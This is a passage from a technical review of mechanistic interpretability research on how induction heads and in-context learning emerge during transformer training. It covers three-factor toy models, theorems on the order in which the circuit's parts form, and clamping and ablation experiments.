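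The HAPAX model's larger advantage when no example has the correct answer is less impressive than it looks. In sentiment classification, where the label is either positive or negative, every example then has the wrong label, so a model can succeed by choosing the label missing from the examples. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7 percent on these prompts but only 28.8 percent on ordinary ones, where guessing would give about 50 percent. It had probably learned to avoid repeating labels rather than to classify sentiment. The past-tense task is better evidence, because the answer is rarely in the examples and a model can't find it just by avoiding repetition.

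Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still reduced few-shot accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that a model must go through the usual burst of induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. A weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture is still possible, because some matching heads remained and could have served as the stepping stone.

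Şahin and colleagues also removed previous-token heads. Removing the top two brought accuracy close to zero in the ordinary model, while the HAPAX model depended on them less. Previous-token heads may therefore support much more than exact copying. If so, training could favor them before the rest of the induction circuit is useful, which would make them more likely to form first.

Accuracy on tasks that call for a new answer also rose later than the in-context learning score. In the runs with other seeds, when no example in the prompt had the correct answer, both models stayed below 3 percent accuracy on these tasks until step 3,000 and then improved together. That is about 1,400 steps, or 3 billion tokens, after the ordinary model's in-context learning score peaked. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy begin to rise around step 1,000, but their tasks were different and their prompts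 could include the correct answer among the examples, so some of that early rise may have come from copying.

The 1,400-step interval shouldn't count as a lead time for induction heads, because the HAPAX model began to improve at the same point without the usual sudden increase in these heads. Their formation therefore doesn't seem to determine when these tasks become possible.

How much few-shot learning relies on induction heads also depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl et al.) compares an ordinary model with one that grew during training by duplicating its layers and one that applies some layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, duplicating layers had also copied early induction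 heads to new places, which gave later training more induction heads to use.

Some uses of context develop much later still. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. A prompt might define "-or" as "big", "-um" as "one" and "-nak" as "many", and give "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud. Asked for the word for many big wugs, a model that combines the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied ending and eight the correct one.

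Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the requested meaning began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the closest example did. The model's accuracy at choosing among four answers passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. Yang and colleagues measured the influence of each part of the prompt by blocking attention to it and recording how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This method gives a clue to the mechanism, but it also measures behavior more sensitively than accuracy does, so the delay doesn't purely reflect internal structure developing before behavior.

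In a smaller model, Yang and colleagues also penalized the heads that favored the copied ending until those heads gave that ending almost no attention. The model still couldn't write the correct form. It had yet to learn to combine definitions, so copying had not been hiding that ability.

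## Theory of why the parts of the circuit appear together

The collapsed-lead reading depends on the parts of the induction circuit being of little use until they can work together. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. While the other parts are weak, a part gets almost no gradient and improves very slowly. As each part strengthens, the gradients on the others grow, so the last stage of learning is fast. The result is a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop, even when the training data and settings never change.

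### A model with three factors

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* illustrates this with a toy model in which three vectors have to be learned through their product. An even simpler version replaces the vectors with single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, which could stand for previous-token attention, matching and copying. The ability is their product, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2.$$

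Each factor follows its own gradient, so $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. With the other two already at 1, $a$ would grow at 0.9, about ninety times as fast.

When the three factors start equal, they stay equal, and the equation becomes $da/dt = a^2(1-a^3)$. While $a$ is small, this is close to $da/dt = a^2$, so $a$ grows slowly from its starting value $a_0$ and then rises sharply at a time of about $1/a_0$. The times below come from solving the equation directly and don't appear in any of the papers.

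| Starting value | Each factor passes 0.5 | Product passes 0.5 | Lead | Lead as share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 1.0 | 1% |

With a starting value of 0.1, the loss takes 7.4 units of time to fall by its first tenth and only 2.1 more to fall by the next eight tenths. With a starting value of 0.01, the first tenth takes 97.4 units, but the next eight tenths still take 2.1.

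The factors lead the product by the same amount of time in both cases, but the lead is a tenth as large a fraction of the longer wait. Fifty checkpoints spaced evenly over that wait would be about two units apart, so often none would fall within the lead. On the collapsed-lead reading, essentially the same thing happens with induction heads.

The model also shows that such a lead can mean little, because its size depends on the threshold chosen for the product. When each factor is at 0.5, the product is 0.125, so the lead of 1.0 is the time the product takes to rise from 0.125 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.125 for the product, there would be no lead. A defender of the counterexample reading could fairly describe the same curves as three parts and an ability emerging together.

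The wait depends strongly on how many parts have to be learned. With one factor fixed at 1 from the start, the product passes 0.5 at time 2.3 if the other two start at 0.1, and at 4.6 if they start at 0.01. With two factors fixed at 1, the times are 0.6 and 0.7 for the same starting values of the remaining factor, and there is no plateau. Clamping applies this reasoning to a real circuit by fixing part of it throughout training to see how quickly the rest forms.

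Singh and colleagues also prove that the starting region of their vector model is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can fall in some directions and rise in others. Moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ from zero in the best direction reduces the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$ with three vectors, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ with two. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\varepsilon^3$ is a millionth and $\varepsilon^2$ is a ten-thousandth. They conclude that each additional part makes the plateau harder to leave.

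### What changes when the parts are unequal

Unequal starting values put the factors in order, but they don't necessarily create a long lead. In the three-number model, the squares of the factors all grow at the same rate, because

$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(c^2)}{dt} = 2abc\,(1-abc).$$

The differences between the squares therefore never change. A factor that starts ahead stays ahead, but it can't grow much until the others do.

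Suppose $a$ starts at 0.3 and $b$ and $c$ start at 0.1. Then $a$ passes 0.5 at time 4.0, when $b$ and $c$ are already at 0.41. They pass 0.5 at 4.5, and the product passes it at 5.4. The larger starting value of $a$ shortens the wait considerably but increases the largest factor's lead over the product only from 1.0 to 1.3. If all three starting values are ten times smaller, $a$ passes 0.5 at about 60.5 and the product at 61.5, so the lead is less than 2 percent of the wait even though $a$ still starts three times as large as the others.

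A part can lead by much more than this only if it is useful by itself. Suppose all three factors start at 0.01, but $a$ also reduces the loss independently, through an extra term $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$. Then $a$ passes 0.5 at time 0.7, and the product passes 0.5 at about 5.6. The lead is nearly 90 percent of the time the product takes to reach 0.5, and the ability emerges far sooner than the 99.1 units it took when no part was useful by itself. The collapsed-lead reading predicts this difference between abilities that have independently useful parts and those that don't.

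This does not show that a transformer behaves like a product of three numbers. In particular, an untrained attention head already spreads its attention fairly evenly over the context, which gives later parts of the model a weak signal from the start of training. The order in which the circuit's parts form depends largely on how they can use that signal.

### From thousands of weights to three

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues analyze this process in a small transformer. Its input is a list of $N$ items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model has to produce that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors drawn anew for each sequence, so memorizing pairs from earlier sequences doesn't help.

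The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It has no MLP layers. Each attention layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of summing the two, which keeps the information from different layers separate. If the item vectors have $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D$ is 32.

The first theorem shows that 19 numbers are enough to describe these weights throughout training, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. Three describe the first attention layer, twelve the second and four the output layer. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating all the items and labels together leaves their distribution unchanged.

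The proof relies on that symmetry. Rotating the data can't change the average gradient, so the gradient can't favor one direction in the item space over another. It can only scale whole blocks of the weight matrices up or down, or strengthen the fixed relation between the position vectors of an item and its label. Zero weights already have this form, and each training step preserves it.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head:

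- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, which is previous-token attention.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label that the second layer retrieves, which is output copying.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and kept the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so it doesn't seem to need the other 16 to form. They also trained a more conventional two-layer transformer on a similar task, with separate query, key and value matrices and a standard optimizer, and found the same three connections in its finished weights. This supports their description of the end result, but it isn't evidence for the order in which the parts formed.

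### Why copying comes first and previous-token attention last

The second theorem concerns the three numbers alone. It proves that they pass ½ in a fixed order, first $\gamma$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, while the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. (A summary in the appendix swaps the labels for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but the proof gives this order.)

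Output copying can start first because it is useful even with untrained attention. The second layer initially returns an average of all $2N$ items and labels, including the correct label, so outputting that average is slightly better than outputting nothing. But the correct label makes up only $1/(2N)$ of the average, so the gradient on $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/N$.

Once the model outputs what the second layer retrieves, retrieving the correct label more strongly lowers the loss. To do this, the second layer needs some trace of each item at the position of its label. The untrained first layer provides one by averaging over everything before the label, including the correct item, but this averaging also dilutes the trace by a factor of about $N$. The gradient on $\beta$ combines both dilutions, so it is proportional to $1/N^2$.

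Previous-token attention sharpens the trace, but a sharper trace helps only to the extent that the second layer uses it for matching. The gradient on $\alpha$ therefore contains $\beta$ as a factor, starts at zero, and becomes substantial only after matching has begun.

This theorem needs several more assumptions:

- Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change, and all three start at zero.
- Training follows the gradient continuously rather than in steps.
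- All item, label and position vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
- The final item always matches the last pair in the list.
- No position can attend to itself, unlike in standard transformers.
- The loss is the squared error on the one requested label.

The matching pair has a fixed location, but the position vectors are random in each sequence, so the model can't find the answer by learning to attend to the last place. The restriction to one prediction is more important, because nothing else in the task rewards attention to the previous token.

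The dependence on $N$ seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that longer contexts make induction heads form after fewer updates. But each sequence in Muşat and colleagues' task has only one answer to learn from, so extra pairs only dilute the signal. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more tokens to predict per update and more repetition to learn from. The theorem may better describe training once these benefits run out, which would fit the suggestion that very long contexts delay the heads.

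### How far each part leads the ability

Muşat and colleagues define in-context learning as having emerged when all three numbers have passed ½. Since $\alpha$ is always the last to pass, it and the ability emerge at the same time by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't independently show that the last part of the circuit appears at the same time as the ability.

Their equations also make it possible to measure the ability by the loss. Under the assumptions above, the loss is

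$$L = \gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2} - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + 1,
\qquad s = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the attention that the final item gives to the correct label, relative to any other position. The loss starts at 1, drops to about $1-1/(2N)$ once $\gamma$ is in place, and then stays nearly flat.

The approximate times below come from solving the published equations numerically for $N=16$. The paper does not report them.

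| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Output copying ($\gamma$) passes ½ | 11 |
| Matching ($\beta$) passes ½ | 260 |
| Previous-token attention ($\alpha$) passes ½ | 450 |
| Loss is a tenth below the plateau | 620 |
| Last label gives half its attention to the item before it | 624 |
| Loss is half its plateau value | 626 |

When $\alpha$ passes ½, the model has acquired in-context learning by the paper's definition, but the loss has barely fallen, from 0.969 on the plateau to about 0.965. Even the last part of the circuit therefore crosses its threshold well before the loss drops. This also holds beyond 16 pairs. For large $N$, the same equations give the three crossings at about $0.7N$, $N^2$ and $1.7N^2$, and the drop in loss at about $2.5N^2$.

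However, when $\alpha$ is ½, there is still very little previous-token attention. The last label in the list gives 5.2 percent of its attention to the item before it, compared with 3.2 percent before training. That share reaches half only at about time 624, almost exactly when the loss halves. The same part therefore leads the behavior by more than a quarter of the wait if a researcher measures the weight, but by almost nothing if they measure the attention pattern.

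The order of matching and previous-token attention also depends on the threshold. Dividing the equation for $\alpha$ by the equation for $\beta$ shows that, for large $N$, $\alpha$ is roughly $\beta^2/2$ until shortly before the loss drops. So $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$ while both are below about 2, and larger afterward. With 16 pairs they cross at about 2.25, so with a threshold of 3, previous-token attention would emerge slightly before matching. The theorem's order is correct for a threshold of ½, but since a higher threshold can reverse it, we shouldn't take it to mean that one part finishes before the next begins.

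The early lead of output copying is much more robust. Copying passes ½ after about 2 percent of the wait, and its lead grows with $N$ both in absolute time and as a share of the total. The collapsed-lead reading therefore predicts that copying will come further ahead of induction as the list gets longer, while previous-token attention will become strong only around the time of the drop.

Output copying forms first, but it is as generic as the copying heads in one-layer models, so this is weak evidence that structure specific to induction comes first. Output copying also has a small effect on behavior as soon as it forms, because the model starts to output a blend of what is in the context. It therefore precedes only the behavior that needs the whole circuit.

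### The same order by a different route

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, also found that transformers learn output copying first, then matching, then previous-token attention. They used sequences of characters whose usual pairings came from Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by an output character chosen for that sequence. A model could store the usual pairings in its weights, but it had to learn the trigger pairings from context. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the output characters with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent.

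To follow the separate parts, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model. They fixed most of its weights at random values and trained three matrices, one for each part of the induction mechanism, along with a layer that could store the usual pairings. With long random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, a matrix can work as a lookup table. It stores pairs of vectors as

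$$W = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top},$$

so that giving it $u_i$ returns mostly the vectors $v_j$ paired with it. The researchers could then check directly what share of the right pairs each matrix had stored.

Three gradient steps are provably enough to build the mechanism: one on the output matrix, one on the matching matrix and one on the previous-token matrix. The first step works because the correct character always appears in the context, while any other character may not. Averaged over many sequences, this small difference in frequency lets the output matrix learn which vector goes with which character. With a step size of $\eta$, a vocabulary of $V$ characters and sequences of length $T$, the learned association has a strength of about $\eta/(VT)$. The gradient for the matching matrix is multiplied by this small number, so it stays very small until the output matrix has improved.

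After the first step, the output matrix has the right associations, but the model's predictions are still close to random because uniform attention gives the matrix a mixture in which the correct character doesn't stand out. In this theoretical case, a useful part of the circuit clearly exists before the ability does.

The proof can't establish the order, though, because the order is fixed in advance. It shows that these steps suffice when taken in this sequence, but not that training all the matrices together would follow the same sequence. It also assumes a single trigger, unlimited data and a loss computed only on the character after the trigger's second appearance. For the matching step, it assumes that keys come only from the first layer's output, while queries and values come only from the original input.

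Better evidence comes from experiments in which Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training iterations and trained the rest. Training the attention matrices made no progress while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right associations while attention was still random. The matching matrix was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix was with the matching matrix frozen. Learning the two together seemed to work better still, possibly because each helps the other.

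The previous-token matrix learned to attend to the previous position much sooner within the first 64 positions than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the model only needs to find a trigger's first appearance, which is usually near the start. A score averaged over all positions would therefore make previous-token attention seem to develop later than it did at the early positions where the model was using it.

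When all the matrices were trained together, the output matrix again improved early, with only a slight gain in predicting the characters that depend on context. Most of the improvement on those characters came later, as the attention matrices improved. So the fact that output copying is learned first isn't just a result of the freezing or the three-step proof.

### Two attention patterns that appear together

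Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only network, followed by a small classifier, on lists of eight items and their labels. As in Muşat and colleagues' task, one item then appeared again and the network had to give its label, this time from 32 possible ones.

In the experiments that tracked the network's attention, accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly perfect. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the eight labels in the list rather than any of the 32, which raises the expected accuracy from about 3 percent to 12.5 percent. Two attention patterns appeared together at the jump. Labels began to attend to the items before them in the first layer, and the final item began to attend to the correct label in the second. The curves were very similar across six random seeds.

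The calculation for $N=16$ suggests a simple explanation for why these results appear to conflict with the order that the other two papers describe. Reddy measured attention, while Muşat and colleagues proved their order for the underlying parameters. In their equations, both attention patterns stay close to uniform for most of the plateau, even though $\beta$ and $\alpha$ have passed ½ one after the other. A plot of attention would therefore show both patterns rising together near the jump. Reddy's simplified account also has three quantities learned in sequence, which Muşat and colleagues match to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

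The slow phase corresponds roughly to output copying, because the network uses labels from the context before it can identify the correct one. They differ in that the classifier can learn to recognize labels and ignore items, whereas Muşat and colleagues' model initially outputs an average of both.

Reddy also found that during the slow phase, the final item began to attend more to labels in general than to items. This shift reliably came before the two attention patterns of the induction head, but the jump did not depend on it. Reddy built a model with three attention parameters and removed the one that let the final item favor labels. The induction head still formed abruptly, and its two attention patterns developed as before.

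This matters for any study that looks for early signals in training records, because a signal can appear first every time, involve the right layer and the right tokens, and still contribute nothing to what follows. The test used a simplified model rather than the full network, but the two had behaved very similarly until then.

### Which assumptions determine the order

Several theoretical results also rely on training the parts in stages. Muşat and colleagues put *Birth of a Transformer* in this group, along with *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024), which shows that a two-layer transformer trained in stages can learn to infer the statistics of a new random sequence from its context. A staged proof can explain why each part becomes learnable once another is in place. However, the researchers partly choose the order of the stages,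 so two proofs with different orders don't necessarily imply different orders in ordinary training.

Muşat and colleagues' second theorem avoids this problem because all three numbers are trained at once, but the order in which the parts emerge still depends on the initialization. With zero weights, attention is uniform, so the output layer and then the matching can learn from averages before any head has learned where to attend. An initialization that gave one head some previous-token attention would strengthen the trace that matching needs and could change the order of the last two parts. Small random weights should behave much like zero weights, but a large model has many heads, any of which might start with some previous-token attention, and the circuit needs only one or two.

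The theoretical tasks probably differ most from language modeling in what the loss rewards. In these tasks, previous-token attention is useful only for induction, so it can't develop until matching begins. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads strengthened before the induction heads and also helped predict common short sequences. This resembles the three-factor model with an extra reward for one factor, which makes that factor form early and the others follow sooner. The theories leave out this reward, so we shouldn't expect the order they predict for the last two parts to hold for ordinary text.

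## Small-model experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training

Smeared keys gave a model one part of the induction circuit from the start of training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues supplied several parts, separately and in combination, by clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training.

### The plateau at 50 percent

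Singh and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each sequence contains images of two different characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give that character's label. The labels come from a set of five and change at random between sequences, so memorizing them doesn't help. Most experiments used 50 characters with one image of each, and only the final label counted toward the loss.

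Guessing among all five labels would give 20 percent accuracy and a loss of 1.61 nats. The model instead plateaued at about 50 percent and 0.69 nats, then jumped to 99.99 percent accuracy. Attention from the final image to the correct label rose along with accuracy. After the jump, the model could also label characters it had never seen and handle pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

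During the plateau, the model has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the context, and it gives each about half the probability. It hasn't learned to tell which label goes with the final image. It is therefore already using its context, much as Reddy's network did during its slow phase.

Some of this early ability comes from outside the induction circuit. At each checkpoint, Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, leaving the second layer's attention and values unchanged. Before the jump, this increased the loss, possibly because the first-layer heads were using rules like the skip-trigrams of one-layer models. By the end of training, it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. During the plateau, the model therefore relies partly on a route that it later stops using, rather than only on an incomplete version of the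 final circuit.

### Supplying one part at a time

For the main clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one of the eight second-layer heads, the one that became strongest in the full model. A model with just this head still goes through a plateau and a jump.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
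| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
| All of layer 1 | Matching and copying | Sharper jump, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The whole match operation, including layer 1 | Copying | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Mostly smooth decline |

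They began by forcing one first-layer head to attend only to the previous token, which made surprisingly little difference. One reason is that a previous-token head must also write the previous token's information in a form the second layer can read. The short sequences may also matter, because a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly already gives half of it to the right image at the first label and a quarter at the second. That share is much smaller in the long lists of the theoretical tasks, so previous-token attention should help more there.

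Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token made learning much slower. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, and their ablations of the trained model support this. When they removed the outputs of the five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads, while keeping the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34 percent. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85 percent.

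To supply all of layer 1, they ran the second layer twice on each sequence. In the first run, each position held the token before it, except that the final image stayed where it was. They reused the resulting attention pattern in a second run, in which the head read its values from the original tokens. The second layer still had to learn to match and to copy, but the jump now took less than half as long. This probably overstates the value of a ready-made previous-token head, because an ordinary model also has to keep information about the current and previous tokens apart within one vector, and the clamp separates them for it.

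The researchers then fixed the second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so the model only had to learn to output the label it was attending to. The loss fell smoothly from the start. In the reverse experiment, they supplied the copying step by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as those labels' logits and ruling out the other three labels. The model still had to learn the first layer's job and the matching, and the plateau returned, though only briefly. When they also supplied the first layer's job, the model had only the matching left to learn, and the plateau mostly disappeared.

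Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits produce the jump:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- **Matching** reads queries and keys from the right parts of the residual stream and compares them.
- **Copying** reads the label and outputs it.

The three-factor model predicts this pattern. The main results held for five initializations. However, Singh and colleagues never trained the layer 1 subcircuit by itself, with both matching and copying supplied. Supplying the layer 1 subcircuit speeds up learning in the rest of the circuit, but we don't know whether its own learning curve would be smooth.

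These experiments show that copying, the simplest part to describe, also affects the timing. Earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on matching, and many assumed that copying was easy.

### Partly formed matching

The clamps in the table make parts of the circuit perfect, which they never are in an ordinary model while it is learning. Singh and colleagues also fixed one second-layer head at various levels of matching, such as 70 percent of its attention on the correct label and 30 percent on the wrong one, and left the other heads free. The weaker the head's preference for the correct label, the more slowly the loss fell, and with no preference the usual plateau returned. The model can therefore learn to copy even when matching is imperfect, which is how parts that are all weak can begin to strengthen one another.

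The loss also fell smoothly when the head attended only to the wrong label. The model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Such a head would count as the opposite of an induction head by the usual attention measure, even though the model uses it to find the correct answer.

Singh and colleagues also gave new models the first-layer weights from fully trained ones and held those weights fixed. A new model learned much faster when it and the trained model had started from the same initial weights than when they had started from different ones. The second layer has to read from the directions in which the first layer writes, and those directions depend on the initial weights. A previous-token head's attention pattern can therefore be complete before the later head can read its output, which matters for studies that use the pattern to date when the previous-token head forms.

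### How classes and labels change the timing

Increasing the number of characters or possible labels generally delayed the jump, but the clamped models show that the two delays have different causes. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels did the reverse. This makes sense because the model has to tell more images apart when there are more characters and output more labels when there are more labels to choose from.

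When Singh and colleagues supplied only layer 1, both changes slowed the learning of the rest of the circuit, so it was impossible to tell whether matching or copying was responsible. Separating the two is therefore useful even if they belong to the same head. The result held for most initializations, though a model with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as one with 10.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They didn't test this, and with natural text a larger vocabulary would also change how the text is tokenized, splitting it into fewer pieces.

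### Smooth learning is not early learning

In an ordinary run, each part can't develop until the others have started to form. So the fact that each part learns smoothly in isolation doesn't imply that the parts grow steadily during the plateau without a visible change in the loss.

In Singh and colleagues' toy model, a vector learns smoothly when the other two are held fixed, but in ordinary training it barely changes for a long time and then moves quickly toward its correct value.

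They ran a similar comparison on the transformer. At each checkpoint from an ordinary run, they replaced the induction head's attention with a perfect pattern. The resulting loss shows how well the head could have copied at that point if its matching had been perfect. Separately, they replaced only the previous-token attention. In both cases, the loss fell suddenly during training, but it fell earlier when they supplied the induction head's whole attention pattern.

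This is the closest the study comes to measuring a lead time. Copying formed before the full circuit, as the theory predicts, but it formed abruptly rather than gradually over the plateau. The comparison is a little uneven because a model given only perfect previous-token attention still has to learn copying, so its loss could hardly have fallen first. Singh and colleagues also don't report when each loss crossed a threshold.

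Clamping shows that how fast a part is learned affects when the jump happens. This is good evidence that the parts depend on each other, as the collapsed-lead reading assumes. But clamping can't show when the part was present in a model trained without it, and parts that depend on each other could also rise almost exactly together.

### Spare heads and faster formation

The full model forms several induction heads, although one is nearly enough. Removing any one second-layer head other than the strongest barely changed accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by about 1 percentage point. Keeping only the strongest gave 98 percent accuracy, so the other seven together perform about as well as the strongest alone.

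The first layer is similarly redundant. Each of the three previous-token heads can support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some support several. When only the best pair of heads computed where the second layer attends, the model's accuracy was about 90 percent.

Singh and colleagues also trained the model from the same starting weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, repeating this for each head. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but the jump came later than in the full model. Training with the strongest head and any one of the others nearly restored the original timing. The additional heads therefore help the ability develop sooner but are not necessary for it.

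The strongest head learned fastest when trained alone and emerged first in the full model, but this pattern didn't hold for the other heads. The head that was third slowest when trained alone emerged second in the full model, possibly because the strongest head was already helping it. How fast a head learns alone therefore doesn't reliably predict when it will form alongside other heads.

### From single tokens to pairs

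In other tasks, small models go through several distinct strategies during training. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. Every sequence had its own probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. Most chains had only two or three possible tokens, and sequences were usually 100 tokens long.

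Suppose a sequence of 1s and 2s nearly always alternates. Half the tokens are 1s, so a model that counts only single tokens will give 1 and 2 equal probability. A model that counts pairs will notice that 2 usually follows 1. If token $i$ has had a successor $N_i$ times, and that successor was $j$ on $c_{ij}$ occasions, the best estimate is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible tokens. If 2 followed 18 of the last 20 occurrences of 1, the estimate is 19/22, or about 86 percent.

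The trained models came close to this using what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. This head attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs a mixture that reflects how often each continuation occurred, rather than copying a single earlier continuation.

The models first guessed uniformly, then used single-token counts for a long time, and finally switched abruptly to pair counts. Edelman and colleagues found this by comparing the models' output probabilities with those of each strategy throughout training. All ten runs, each with a different random seed, went through these stages in the same order, though the switch to pair counts came at different times. One-layer models stayed at the single-token stage even with eight times as much training.

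When the model had three heads per layer and each token in the sequences depended on the previous two, training had one more stage. The model learned single-token statistics, then pair statistics, then triple statistics, with a plateau before each jump.

### Whether the simple strategy delays the complex one

Edelman and colleagues tested whether single-token counting is a useful first step toward pair counting or gets in the way. They trained models on a range of data, from data where single-token counts gave nearly the best possible predictions to data where they were useless. Models trained on data where single-token counts were useless learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original data.

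Edelman and colleagues treat this as evidence that the simple strategy delays the complex one. But the data also differ in how useful pair counting is. The probability that the next token is a 1 depends on whether the current token is a 1 or a 2, and their recipe implies that these two probabilities differ on average by about 0.1 at the single-token extreme and about 0.5 at the other. The models may therefore have learned faster partly because the signal was stronger.

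Edelman and colleagues' theoretical analysis of a simplified model gives the claim some independent support. The model has only two trainable parts, a matching matrix and a set of position weights that set how far back to look. When both parts start with uniform values and the chains have two possible tokens, the first training step strengthens the match between a token and itself about four times as much as the match between different tokens. But it also shifts the position weights toward the current token, which favors single-token counting. The weight for the previous token doesn't grow the most until the second step.

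Matching therefore starts to form before previous-token attention, as it also does in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Edelman and colleagues say the evidence for this order is less clear in the full transformer.

Partway through training, the simplified model also puts weight on the tokens one, three and five positions back, even though only the previous token is useful. The same pattern appears in the transformer's position weights shortly before the second drop in loss. The weight on the previous token, which the circuit needs, therefore develops shortly before the drop, along with weights the circuit doesn't need. Edelman and colleagues don't report how long before the drop this happens.

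### A different circuit in each phase

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used a problem that copying can't solve. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same 64 items. The model sees four items with their labels under one task and must label a different item under the same task. To do this, it has to work out from the examples which task applies and remember that task's label for the new item.

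A two-layer model with one head per layer went through three phases:

| Accuracy | What the model uses | Main attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item alone | Both layers attend to the new item |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels in the context | Layer 1 attends to labels; layer 2 attends to the new item |
| 100% | The pairing of items with labels | Layer 1 joins each label to its item; layer 2 attends to the joined pairs |

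In the lowest phase, the model has learned the possible labels for an item but can't identify which of the three tasks applies, so it is right about a third of the time. In the middle phase, the labels in the context improve its accuracy even though it doesn't use information about which items they belong to.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, $K$ items and $K$ labels, with no label repeated within a task. The model remembers two possible labels for the new item. If one of them appears in the context, it already belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. The wrong label appears among the four examples with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

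$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

which is 79 percent with 8 items and 56 percent with 32. Models restricted to the middle phase's attention patterns came very close to the predicted values.

The formula also helps explain why the middle phase disappeared in the three-task version when there were 128 or more items, because a strategy creates a visible stage only if it improves predictions enough.

Minegishi and colleagues tested the link between circuits and accuracy by restricting a model to one phase's attention patterns from the start of training. Its accuracy rose only to that phase's level. A model restricted to the final phase's patterns went straight to 100 percent, so the earlier circuits are not necessary for reaching that accuracy. On a plain copying task, an unrestricted model also learned in a single phase.

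In the ordinary three-phase runs, the attention measures changed at the same points as accuracy. The first layer did not start joining labels to their items, as a previous-token head does, until the final phase began. That favors the counterexample reading. However, the theory shows that weights can change well before attention patterns do, so Minegishi and colleagues, who measured attention, may have missed earlier changes in the weights.

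### Competition between possible circuits

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise mathematical explanation for another case in which a simple solution delays induction. A two-layer model has to predict the second token of a pair from the context. Most common tokens have a usual partner, so the model can often answer from memory, but rare tokens have no partner it could memorize.

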